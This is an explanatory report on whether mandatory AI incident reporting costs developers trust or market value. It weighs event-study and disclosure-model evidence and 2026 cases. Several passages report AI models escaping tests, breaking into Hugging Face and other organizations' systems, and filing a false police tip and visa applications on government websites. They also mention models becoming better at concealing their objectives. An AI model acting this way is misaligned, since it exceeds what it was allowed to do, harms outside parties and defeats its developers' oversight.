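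*Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, credits three of the signers, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, with the California, New York and Illinois laws respectively. The signers wrote that they did not see pacing as a replacement for "robust actions" by states, the federal government or international bodies. They turned to the companies because they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act. They asked for a voluntary agreement, which would not count as a forced slowdown, and their support for it doesn't show that they would back a government order.

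Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, noted in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed a slower pace and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. Carson concluded that Congress should make incident reporting mandatory, guarantee independent auditors continuing access and set binding standards for risky internal tests, but he did not ask Congress to impose a slowdown. His reporting duty would extend to incidents during internal training and testing and would make companies preserve the underlying logs, so it would cost more than state filings do now.

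Incident reporting and a slowdown could complement each other. A pacing agreement that lasts until safety has demonstrably caught up needs evidence of whether it has, and reports of incidents and near misses could supply some of it. A slower pace would give companies time to correct the problems those reports reveal before they train the next model. A government that wanted both would still have to justify the cost of the slowdown separately, because the low cost of reporting does not reduce it.

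## Whether disclosure costs more than the incident itself

Filing a report takes little staff time, so most of the dispute over reporting laws is about how much trust a company loses by admitting an incident, beyond what it would have lost anyway. The state AI laws are too new to show this, but researchers have studied similar admissions by hacked companies, financial firms and hospitals. In the closest comparison, companies that disclosed a cyberattack lost much less of their value than companies that outsiders caught hiding one. But the hidden attacks were probably worse to begin with, so the difference is hard to interpret.

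### How an event study works

An event study estimates an event's effect on a company's value by comparing its share return with the return expected without the event. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used a standard version to study British companies that regulators had punished. They took 260 trading days of returns, about a year's worth, ending two days before each announcement, and estimated how the company's shares normally moved with the market:

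- expected return = α + β × market return
- abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Here α is the shares' average return on a day when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly they follow the market when it does. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market falls 1% on the day a company announces an incident, its shares should fall 1.2%. If they fall 3%, the abnormal return is −1.8%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days, then average them across many companies because any one company's shares may have moved for unrelated reasons.

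The method works only if investors learned the news on a clear date and no other news came out at the same time. This can rule out most of the available cases. Armour and colleagues found 83 announcements about listed companies or their subsidiaries and kept 40. They dropped 28 because information about the case or investigation had already come out, for example through press speculation or the company's own statements, and 15 because the compensation was unknown, the ownership had changed or there was other company news.

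The estimated loss also depends on the benchmark. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), a consultancy's guide, warns that AI news about one company can move the shares of others and distort the estimate. If investors expect customers to switch to a rival, the rival's shares rise, and so does any industry index that includes them. Comparing the first company's shares with that index then overstates its loss.

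### Separating the disclosure from the incident

Even a perfect event study doesn't isolate the cost of disclosure. When a company announces an incident, its shares fall partly because investors learn of losses the company would have borne anyway, such as $40 million in repairs and refunds. The rest of the fall reflects the consequences of people finding out, such as customers leaving or lawsuits from people who would otherwise never have known they had a claim.

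| What happens after the incident | Direct damage | Loss because outsiders know | Loss because the company seems to have hidden it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company discloses it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outsiders expose it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody outside finds out | Yes | No | No |

A law that made every incident public would reduce losses for companies that outsiders would have exposed anyway and increase them for companies that would have kept the incident secret. If a law requires only a confidential report, a company that complies may still not have disclosed the incident to its customers and investors.

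An ideal study would compare similar incidents across all three rows, but researchers have no data on incidents that nobody discovers. They can compare only the top two rows, and companies partly choose which of those they end up in.

### What publicity costs, and whom the company harmed

British financial regulation offered an unusually clean way to measure the cost of becoming known. From 2001 to early 2011, regulators usually investigated in private and announced the misconduct and the penalty together once they had finished. Lawsuits by investors were practically unknown in Britain, so the fall in the share price was unlikely to include expected damages. Armour and colleagues could therefore subtract the payments and treat the rest as lost reputation:

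- reputational loss = fall in market value − fine − compensation

Over the three days around the announcement, the average company lost 1.68% of its value. Fines came to 0.15% and compensation to 0.12%, which leaves a reputational loss of 1.41%. That is about nine times the average fine, or five times fines and compensation together. The researchers checked whether this loss was just the profit companies would forgo by stopping the misconduct, and found no sign that it was.

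This is good evidence for one part of the critics' case, since publicity cost these companies far more than the penalty did. But the loss differed sharply according to whom the company had harmed. In 26 cases it had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products, and the reputational loss averaged 2.31%. In the other 14 it had harmed third parties or the public, for example by failing to guard against money laundering, and its shares rose on average by an amount indistinguishable from zero. Armour and colleagues explain that customers and investors will deal with a company on worse terms once they learn it has abused their trust, while people who were never at risk have less reason to change their behavior.

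If the same holds for AI, a developer that leaks its customers' data should expect to lose more than one whose model harms a stranger. But the line between harm to customers and harm to third parties may be less clear for AI. When a model escapes its developer's control and attacks another company, every customer learns something about a product they also use, whereas depositors learn little about their own savings when a bank fails to report transactions. The 14 third-party cases were also mostly compliance failures, and none resembles an accident that kills 50 people.

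In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties. If investors don't punish harm to third parties, reporting it should do little damage to a developer's reputation, and fear of bad publicity won't do much to prevent it.

These companies also faced a regulator's finding that they had broken the rules. A developer's own short report of an incident may well cost it less, particularly if the report goes only to a state office.

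### When companies reveal bad news and when they hide it

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately set out a theory of why a company might disclose bad news even if no law required it. Suppose investors know that four companies have each had one incident, costing $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $40 million, but don't know which company had which.

1. If all four stay silent, investors take the average, $25 million, off the value of each.
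2. The companies that lost $10 million and $20 million can do better by proving what they lost, so they disclose.
3. Investors now know that the other two lost $35 million on average. The company that lost $30 million therefore discloses as well.
4. Only the company that lost $40 million is still silent, and its silence tells investors exactly what it lost.

This process works only if investors know that each company has something to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when investors can't tell whether a silent company is hiding an incident or never had one, they reduce its value only a little, so a company with a serious incident can hide among those that had none. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) applied this model to hacked companies.

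Suppose a company has an incident with probability p, and the resulting loss is equally likely to be any size from nothing to 10% of the company's value. If the company stays silent, investors can't tell whether it had an incident, so they mark down its value. The company discloses losses smaller than that markdown and hides larger ones. The markdown is 10% × (1 − √(1 − p²)) ÷ p of the company's value.

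| Chance that a company has had an incident | Largest loss it will disclose | Share of incidents disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0% of its value | 10% |
| 60% | 3.3% | 33% |
| 80% | 5.0% | 50% |
| 100% | 10% | All |

The last row reproduces the result of Grossman and Milgrom. In every other row, companies hide their worst incidents, and they hide more of them when investors think incidents are rarer. AI developers probably belong near the top of the table for incidents inside their own systems, because outsiders have little idea how often they occur.

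A legal duty to disclose publicly makes it an offense to stay silent about a reportable incident, so silence becomes riskier. If most companies comply, investors can also view silence more favorably, because it suggests that the company had no reportable incident or failed to notice one. In the first row of the table, investors mark down every silent company by about 1%, including the 80% that had no incident. A public reporting law that companies obeyed would remove most of that discount, so developers with clean records could benefit. Confidential reporting would not give them this benefit, because investors never see who reported.

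The law would also change which incidents become public. Voluntary disclosures tend to be about mild incidents, and a mandate would add severe ones. The average fall in share prices after a disclosure would therefore grow, even if disclosing any given incident cost no more than before. Anyone who compared the averages from before and after the law would wrongly conclude that it had made disclosure more expensive.

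Some evidence suggests that legal duties to disclose make companies less likely to hide attacks. Amir and colleagues found that companies incorporated in states that require them to notify the attorney general of certain data breaches withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19% elsewhere. The first group had only 51 attacks, about six of them withheld, and the difference is only weakly significant.

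The wording of the reporting duty may also matter. In a later study of insider trading, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that when state law clearly required managers to report a cyberattack, they were less likely to trade on the news before disclosing it. When they had more discretion, they tended to trade on the news they withheld. This fits the worry that vague triggers in the AI laws make it easier not to report.

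### Cyberattacks that companies disclosed or withheld

Amir and colleagues (2018) ran the closest test of whether a company loses more by disclosing an incident or by having outsiders expose it. They studied 276 cyberattacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if the company knew about it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then discovered it. They compared each company's share return with the whole market's, a simpler benchmark than the one Armour and colleagues used.

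| | Disclosed by the company | Withheld, then exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Abnormal return after 3 trading days | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Abnormal return after 30 trading days | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Severity on a scale of 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Damage later reported by the company, as a share of its market value | 0.62% (19 cases) | 1.81% (13 cases) |

Neither figure for disclosed attacks is statistically distinguishable from zero, so disclosing may have cost these companies nothing on average. The losses after exposure are significant and persisted for at least 60 trading days. However, Tosun found in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* that share prices fell only briefly when a company's first hack became public, although the company's policies could change for up to five years.

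Waiting to disclose an attack didn't seem to matter much if the company eventually disclosed it itself. In 20 cases a company did so two weeks or more after learning of the attack, and its shares did no worse than those of companies that disclosed sooner. But when an outsider exposed an attack that the company had known about for more than two weeks, the average loss was 4.83%, compared with 1.30% when the company had known for less time. These results give no reason to think New York's 72-hour deadline will protect a developer's reputation better than California's 15-day deadline, whatever its effect on public safety.

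Outsiders also discovered the other 86 attacks, but in those cases the company said that the damage was immaterial or ignored the reports, and its shares did not fall significantly. The average loss across these and the 47 withheld attacks was about 0.64% over 30 trading days, almost the same as for attacks that companies disclosed. Some of these companies may have first heard of the attack from the outsiders, so they weren't necessarily hiding anything. Exposure was expensive mainly when the attack was serious and the company had known about it.

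### The break-even chance of exposure

A company deciding whether to disclose an incident or hide it can compare two costs. Disclosing costs D for certain. Hiding costs E, but only if outsiders find out, which happens with probability q. Disclosing is cheaper when D is less than q × E, which means q is greater than D ÷ E.

With the 30-day figures for cyberattacks, the break-even chance of exposure is 0.72 ÷ 3.56, or about 20%, and a company that expects a higher chance would do better to disclose. From the same two numbers, Amir and colleagues used Dye's model to estimate that a company discloses an attack only when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that it is hiding one. That 40% measures investors' suspicion, not the chance that someone discovers the attack.

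The 20% figure is correct only if disclosing a withheld attack would have cost 0.72%, as it did for the attacks that companies chose to disclose. If the withheld attacks were worse, disclosing them would have cost more.

| What disclosing a withheld attack might have cost | Break-even chance of exposure |
|---|---|
| 0.72%, the same as for disclosed attacks | 20% |
| 0.82%, if the loss rises in proportion to the severity score | 23% |
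| 1.08%, if statistical controls for severity and company traits are right | 30% |
| 2.09%, if the loss rises in proportion to reported damage | 59% |
| 3.56%, the same as exposure | 100% |

In the third row, Amir and colleagues adjusted for severity, company size, profitability and other traits, and withheld attacks still cost 2.48 percentage points more than disclosed ones. The fourth row relies on damage figures from only 32 companies. In the last row, hiding an attack never costs more than disclosing it.

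Amir and colleagues' own correction for selection supports the last row. They used differences between state disclosure laws to predict which companies would withhold news of an attack, and concluded that withholding in itself did not reduce share prices. But the state laws predicted withholding only weakly, and the estimated effect was large and positive over three days but large and negative over 30. The estimate is too imprecise to show that hiding an attack is harmless.

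These losses also need a correction in the other direction, because they include damage that the company would have suffered even if the incident had stayed secret. Subtracting the reported damage of 1.81% from both sides of the fourth row leaves a cost of 0.28% for disclosing and 1.75% for exposure, which lowers the break-even point from 59% to 16%. A manager who cares about next month's share price would use the higher figure, but a long-term owner should use the lower one, because the damage will reduce the company's profits whether or not it discloses the incident.

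Whether companies would disclose voluntarily then depends on how likely exposure is. Amir and colleagues estimated from industry totals that about 38% of attacks on information companies become known, roughly eight times the average rate across industries, which puts the average at about 5%. Both figures include attacks that companies disclosed themselves, so the chance that a hidden attack is exposed must be lower. Hiding an attack would often be cheaper at the average rate, even if the break-even point were 16%.

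The fines in the AI laws barely change this calculation. If exposure cost a $100 billion company 3.56% of its value, it would lose $3.56 billion, and a $1 million state fine would add almost nothing. Even a $300 million European fine would lower the break-even point only from about 20% to 19%.

An AI developer's chance of being exposed depends on whether the incident leaves traces outside the company. Promptly reporting a death is likely to harm the developer less than trying to hide it. A duty to report that a model deceived its developer could damage the developer's reputation where silence would not have, but only if the report became public.

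### Hospitals that admit their errors

Share prices reflect lost trust and expected lawsuits together, and critics of reporting fear both. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), a summary of the cyberattack study on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that litigation is probably the real reason companies stay silent, though they usually say the attack was immaterial. Hospitals have also long feared that admitting an error would invite a lawsuit.

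From July 2001, the University of Michigan Health System investigated malpractice claims, and admitted fault and offered compensation when it found an error. When it found none, it explained its conclusion and defended itself if necessary. By February 2003 it was also actively looking for patient injuries, partly through staff reports. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) examined 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007 in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*.

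Lawsuits fell about 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75 a month for every 100,000 patient visits and hospital discharges. All new claims, including those that never reached court, fell by 36%. The time to resolve a typical claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and total liability costs fell by 59% relative to the system's revenue. The average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000. Thirty-five of the later claims were still open, but even if all had become lawsuits, the number of lawsuits a year would have fallen from 39 to 23.

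The program may not have caused all of the decline. Kachalia and colleagues had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling throughout Michigan late in the period. Kachalia said in the Harvard Gazette's *Early action on medical errors cuts claims costs* (2010) that several factors might explain the decline. The researchers drew the safest conclusion, that a hospital can disclose its errors and offer compensation without increasing its total claims and costs.

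Later results are similar. Medical Economics' *Medical error disclosure program cuts costs claims* describes a study of about 651,000 patient visits for digestive diseases. After a disclosure program began, claims fell from about 16 to 7 per 100,000 visits, and the average liability per claim fell from about $167,000 to $81,000. The study included only 66 claims, so the exact figures are uncertain, and it was another before-and-after comparison.

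These hospitals did much more than a reporting law requires. They disclosed errors to the injured patients rather than to a government office, and they offered money, which may explain more of the fall in lawsuits than the admissions do. A 2002 Pennsylvania law that aimed to increase disclosure by hospitals is closer to a mandate. According to *Breaking the Silence*, a study of nurses in Saudi Arabia that reviews earlier research, claims per 1,000 admissions did not change in Pennsylvania. Claims involving disclosed errors settled for much more than others, with the largest settlements for severe injuries. Disclosure may have strengthened patients' cases, or hospitals may have been more likely to disclose serious errors, which would have been expensive anyway.

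Despite the encouraging results, few hospitals copied Michigan. At a 2017 conference, David Mayer of the hospital group MedStar Health said such programs "remain the exception in healthcare", according to the *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*. Fear of lawsuits, even if exaggerated, could explain this, and AI developers might behave the same way.

### Event studies of AI incidents

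A few researchers have begun to study how markets react to AI failures. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies, found that the failures reduced the companies' value. The study measured the combined effect of each failure and the news about it, so it doesn't show how much the companies would have lost if they had kept quiet or disclosed the failures before anyone else did.

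Separating the cost of disclosure from the cost of the incident would require many AI incidents that companies disclosed themselves, and very few exist. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%). If share returns over 30 days typically vary by about 10 percentage points for unrelated reasons, an average over 33 incidents would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. That is more than twice the 0.72% loss that followed disclosed cyberattacks, so an effect of that size would be impossible to detect.

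Allmendinger and colleagues also cite work by Tianqi Jiang and others, who found that share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have allowed for the possibility in advance, in which case candor would have helped these companies. But warning that a chatbot may give false answers is very different from admitting that it gave one that hurt somebody. Companies that issue warnings may also be larger or better understood by investors, which could by itself reduce the reaction.

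The sample covers only companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so it leaves out some of the developers that matter most, such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. A single incident is also unlikely to measurably move the share price of a company as large as Alphabet.

### How far the findings apply to AI developers

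Dye's explanation of why companies hide bad news applies well to AI developers, because it requires only that outsiders can't tell whether there is anything to hide. Some of the traits associated with hiding cyberattacks may also be common among AI developers. Companies that withheld attacks had about 10 stock analysts following them on average, compared with 14 for companies that disclosed, and private developers get less of this scrutiny. Managers whose pay depended more on shares and options withheld attacks more often, in 33% of cases compared with 23%. But high-technology companies were more likely to disclose, perhaps because they faced a greater risk of lawsuits or were better at finding attacks.

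The percentages transfer much less well to AI incidents. Disclosure might cost an AI developer more than the 0.72% suggests, because a hacked company is partly a victim, whereas a developer whose model misbehaves has to explain a fault in its own product. But many AI incidents harm nobody, and investors may ignore them just as they ignored attacks that companies called immaterial.

The studies of cyberattacks and financial penalties also measured reactions to public news. Strauss and colleagues propose treating AI incidents like cybersecurity incidents under securities law, which would produce the same kind of news, so the share-price evidence is most relevant to their proposal. The incidents to disclose would include major service outages and errors that must be put right for many customers. Both harm customers directly, and the British evidence suggests that a company should expect to lose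 trust after incidents of this sort.

Reports under the California, New York and Illinois laws are confidential, and none of these studies covers a confidential report that later leaks. Customers might give the developer credit for having told the authorities, or they might react as if it had been caught hiding the incident, since it told the government and not them. A developer can reduce that risk by telling affected customers when it files the report, and the Michigan results give some reason to think this need not lead to more lawsuits if it also offers compensation. Telling those affected is much easier when one customer has lost data than when the harm is spread across the public.

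Private developers have no publicly traded shares, so researchers would have to look for a loss of trust in canceled contracts, slower sales, harder fundraising or departing staff. They would also need to compare these with what the developer's competitors experienced over the same period.

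## What happened to AI companies that disclosed incidents in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the public about incidents in 2026, and what happened to them next could show whether they lost trust. OpenAI faced a lawsuit, a state investigation and questions from senators. The White House rebuked Anthropic, but the company's quarterly revenue grew by 47% and it later sold shares to the public. Disclosure could still have cost Anthropic money, since its sales were changing so fast for other reasons that a loss of a billion dollars would be hard to see.

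The table compares the three main disclosures. Its details come from Arnold and Llerena, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026).

| | OpenAI, July 21 | Anthropic, July 30 | Anthropic, October 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face | Models under test broke into the systems of three organizations | Models misused government and other websites |
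| What outsiders already knew | Hugging Face had announced the attack on July 16 | The two organizations Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing | The State Department and the Philadelphia police had received the submissions, apparently without knowing their source |
| Time from discovery to publication | Unclear from OpenAI's first account | Six days | About two weeks |

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

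When Hugging Face announced the attack, it said that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out from start to finish. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. OpenAI had no clear legal duty to disclose this, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI's disclosure mainly added the name of the company responsible.

On September 29, ten weeks after OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face hack, a public interest law group called LASST sued the company in a California state court. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also alleged that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again,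 and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had violated the state's consumer protection laws, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Members of a US Senate subcommittee also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for answers about the Hugging Face breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

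These are the clearest costs that followed any of the three disclosures, and disclosure seems to have caused at least part of them. If OpenAI had kept quiet and nobody had traced the attack, LASST and Marshall would not have known to sue or subpoena the company. The size of that part depends on how likely Hugging Face or the police were to identify OpenAI anyway. If the chance was 50%, OpenAI could have expected about half of these legal costs even if it had said nothing. A company that investigators identify also has to explain why it kept quiet.

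The lawsuit is weaker evidence about the state reporting laws, because LASST would probably not have learned whose agents were responsible if OpenAI had only filed a confidential report with a state office. The case does support the critics' view that a public admission can attract plaintiffs who were not harmed, since Hugging Face didn't bring the suit.

### Anthropic's disclosures in July and October

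Anthropic found its first three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had reached the internet when it shouldn't have. It identified all three incidents by the next day. On July 27 it told the affected organizations it could reach, and on July 30 it published its account. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that one victim had not heard from the company by then.

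A rival's bad publicity made Anthropic look harder for problems, which is a counterexample to the fear that publicity discourages developers from looking. Anthropic disclosed voluntarily, but its disclosure also fits Dye's theory that outsiders' suspicion encourages disclosure, because staying silent had become riskier after July 21, when anyone could ask whether other developers' models had done the same thing.

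Unlike most incident reports, the July account also included the number of tests in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to unauthorized access, or about one in 23,500. Outsiders could have learned of the three incidents from the victims, but only Anthropic could supply the total number of runs. The rate doesn't measure how serious the incidents were. In the worst, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

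Some readers suspected that the disclosure might even help the company. The analyst firm Constellation Research asked "Real worry or marketing?" in the headline of *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. An account of a model breaking into real companies advertises what the model can do. Anthropic also used its account to distinguish itself from OpenAI, pointing out that it had found the incidents through its own review, that its models had used an open internet connection while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw, and that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real. A company that publishes voluntarily can choose this framing, but a state filing is limited to a short, plain statement.

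The incidents themselves disrupted Anthropic's work, apart from any publicity. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, a week before it published anything. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically generated summary, also lists a temporary halt in training, stronger security and organizational changes. A developer that kept its incidents secret would have needed much the same measures.

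The reaction in July does not seem to have discouraged Anthropic from publishing unflattering results. In a later assessment, it reported that two newer models did much less harm in a simulated repeat of one incident, but still misbehaved "at concerning rates".

In October, Anthropic disclosed another set of incidents. They included the false police tip and the 20 incomplete visa applications described earlier, which a model had submitted in May (one) and August (19). According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Anthropic did not name the affected organizations because some had asked it not to, and it restricted some kinds of internet access during training. It judged these incidents less severe than earlier ones.

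Even so, the official response was harsher than in July. The White House task force called the models' use of government systems "unauthorized and fraudulent". It told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the organizations involved, and to help anyone harmed. It also said notification was "not optional" for any AI company, as Curi and colleagues report.

The difference may be because the government was one of the victims this time and Anthropic had known about the incidents since late September. The task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". From this one case, a critic of reporting could reasonably say that Anthropic was publicly scolded for coming forward. A supporter could reasonably answer that much of the scolding was about the delay, which a clear deadline would have helped the company avoid.

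The October publication may also have been less voluntary than it looked. Anthropic contacted the State Department on Thursday and the task force on Friday, then published its report late that day. By Friday evening, the task force had announced that it expected full transparency with the public.

### What Anthropic told investors

Seventeen days later, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company must file before first offering shares to the public. About 90 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks that could, among other things, "adversely affect our reputation and brand", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's offering.

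Anthropic told investors that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got around them. It warned that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. It also acknowledged that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because the models have become better at concealing their objectives.

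The filing's warning of "significant reputational harm" concerns Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon rather than an incident, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic warned that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. An incident could cost it sales in the same ways.

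Investors can't tell from these risk factors how much Anthropic expects to lose. Companies describe risks at length partly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned, and they rarely attach a probability or a dollar amount. Mills called these some of the most extreme risk factors in the history of public offerings, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business.

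An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that for investors, AI failures could mean legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. The first three have already begun to appear at OpenAI or Anthropic. Lost trust is harder to observe, and sales figures are the best place to look for it.

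### Sales after the July disclosure

On October 14, Anthropic told investors that its third-quarter revenue had reached $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). That was 45% more than in the second quarter. An amended filing on November 2 raised the figure to just under $17.0 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter. The first-quarter figure in the table is calculated from the half-year total in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

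| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion, or 144% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion, or 47% |

Growth therefore slowed sharply in both dollar and percentage terms in the quarter when Anthropic disclosed its first incidents. That quarter ended nine days before the October disclosure, so these figures don't reflect how customers reacted to the visa applications or the false tip.

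Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed because Anthropic's models had become less attractive than its rivals'. He mentions dislike of several Opus models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and problems over how long Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data. He also mentions claims that customers use AI less in the third quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, points to price cuts and discounts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Growth would have been about 52% without them, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown.

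Neither writer mentions the incidents as a cause. This is some evidence that the incidents mattered less than price and quality, but customers don't always say why they leave, and an incident could make a company more likely to switch if it already has doubts about data retention. Anthropic attributed the quarter's operating loss of $567 million mainly to $5 billion of computing power bought at short notice and $2 billion in charges for matching donations.

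The company's customer figures look healthy, but they would be slow to show a loss of trust because they count revenue over the previous twelve months. Rijo reports that on September 30, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over that period, and about 250 had brought in more than $10 million. A customer that spent $15,000 a month from October 2025 and left the day after the July disclosure would have spent $150,000, so it would still count toward the $100,000 group at the end of September.

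Revenue retention has a similar weakness. Anthropic reported a figure of about 900%, which by the usual definition means that customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending nine times as much. Increases that large among the customers who stayed could keep the figure very high even if a noticeable number had left.

### Why growth does not show that disclosure was free

Measuring what the July disclosure cost Anthropic requires knowing how fast the company would have grown without it. Each percentage point of third-quarter growth was worth about $116 million, so small changes in the assumed growth rate greatly change the estimated cost.

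| Assumed growth without the disclosure | Assumed revenue | Implied effect of the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $16.2 billion | Gain of $0.8 billion |
| 47% | $17.0 billion | None |
| 50% | $17.3 billion | Loss of $0.4 billion |
| 60% | $18.5 billion | Loss of $1.5 billion |

Growth had been 144% in the previous quarter, so nobody could have predicted the next quarter's growth to within ten points. All four rows are compatible with the reported revenue. The disclosure could also have increased revenue, if some customers saw it as a sign of honesty or of a powerful model. The figures do rule out a mass departure of customers, because revenue could hardly have risen by $5.4 billion if most of them had left.

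If some customers lost trust in Anthropic that summer, the July disclosure was only one possible reason. The June withdrawal order had taken two of its models offline just before the quarter began, and its dispute with the Pentagon continued in the courts. In early September, a researcher quit the company and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives", which set off wider public alarm, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors about public hostility to AI and to the data centers it needs.

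Alarm about the whole industry could also keep customers from leaving a developer they no longer trust. A business that becomes nervous about Anthropic will switch only if another developer seems safer, and that summer the most obvious alternative, OpenAI, had just disclosed a breach of its own. Customers might stay and ask for stricter contract terms, or delay giving AI agents access to important systems. Neither response would necessarily show up in a quarter's revenue.

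Comparing developers can remove some of these shared influences. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others. OpenAI had disclosed an incident nine days before Anthropic did, and only OpenAI faced the lawsuit and the subpoena. It would be surprising for OpenAI to do better if disclosure were the main reason customers left. The comparison suggests that model quality mattered more, but it can't show how much disclosure hurt either company, because both disclosed.

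Comparing companies that disclosed incidents with one that didn't would be more informative, but it could also misstate the loss. Suppose the July disclosure caused customers to move $100 million of spending from Anthropic to a rival that disclosed nothing. Anthropic's sales would fall by $100 million and the rival's would rise by $100 million, so the comparison would show a loss of $200 million, twice the true figure. If the disclosure also hurt the rival's sales, the comparison would understate the loss. A researcher would need to know which customers switched and where they went.

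Even a perfect estimate for these three disclosures might not apply to mandatory reports. The companies chose what to publish, except to the extent that Hugging Face and the White House forced them to disclose. Neither the companies nor officials reported any deaths or injuries from these incidents, and a mandate would make companies disclose more serious ones.

### Share prices and the Bard error

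Neither company had publicly traded shares when it made these disclosures, so there was no public share price to show lost trust sooner than quarterly revenue would. Anthropic priced its public offering on November 18, 40 days after the October disclosure. The incidents evidently did not prevent it from raising money from the public, though they may have affected the price investors were willing to pay.

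A standard event study isn't possible yet because it needs about a year of earlier returns, and Anthropic's shares could have traded for fewer than a dozen days by early December. Later reports about old incidents won't help much either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), for example, appeared on Saturday, December 5, when the stock market was closed, and investors had known about the incidents since October.

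Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, gave some indication of Anthropic's value before it listed. Mowshowitz says the company's implied value on these markets fell by about 4% on the news of its third-quarter revenue. Prices around July 30 and October 9 could show whether traders also reacted to the disclosures, although such markets are often small and easy for a few traders to move.

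The best-known fall in a company's shares after an AI error followed a news report rather than a disclosure by the company. On February 8, 2023, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, closed almost 8% lower, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. Reuters had pointed out that Google's new chatbot, Bard, gave a wrong answer about a space telescope in an advertisement. The wider US market fell by about 1% that day, so Alphabet's abnormal return was between −6% and −7%. That loss is roughly nine times the average 30-day loss after companies disclosed cyberattacks.

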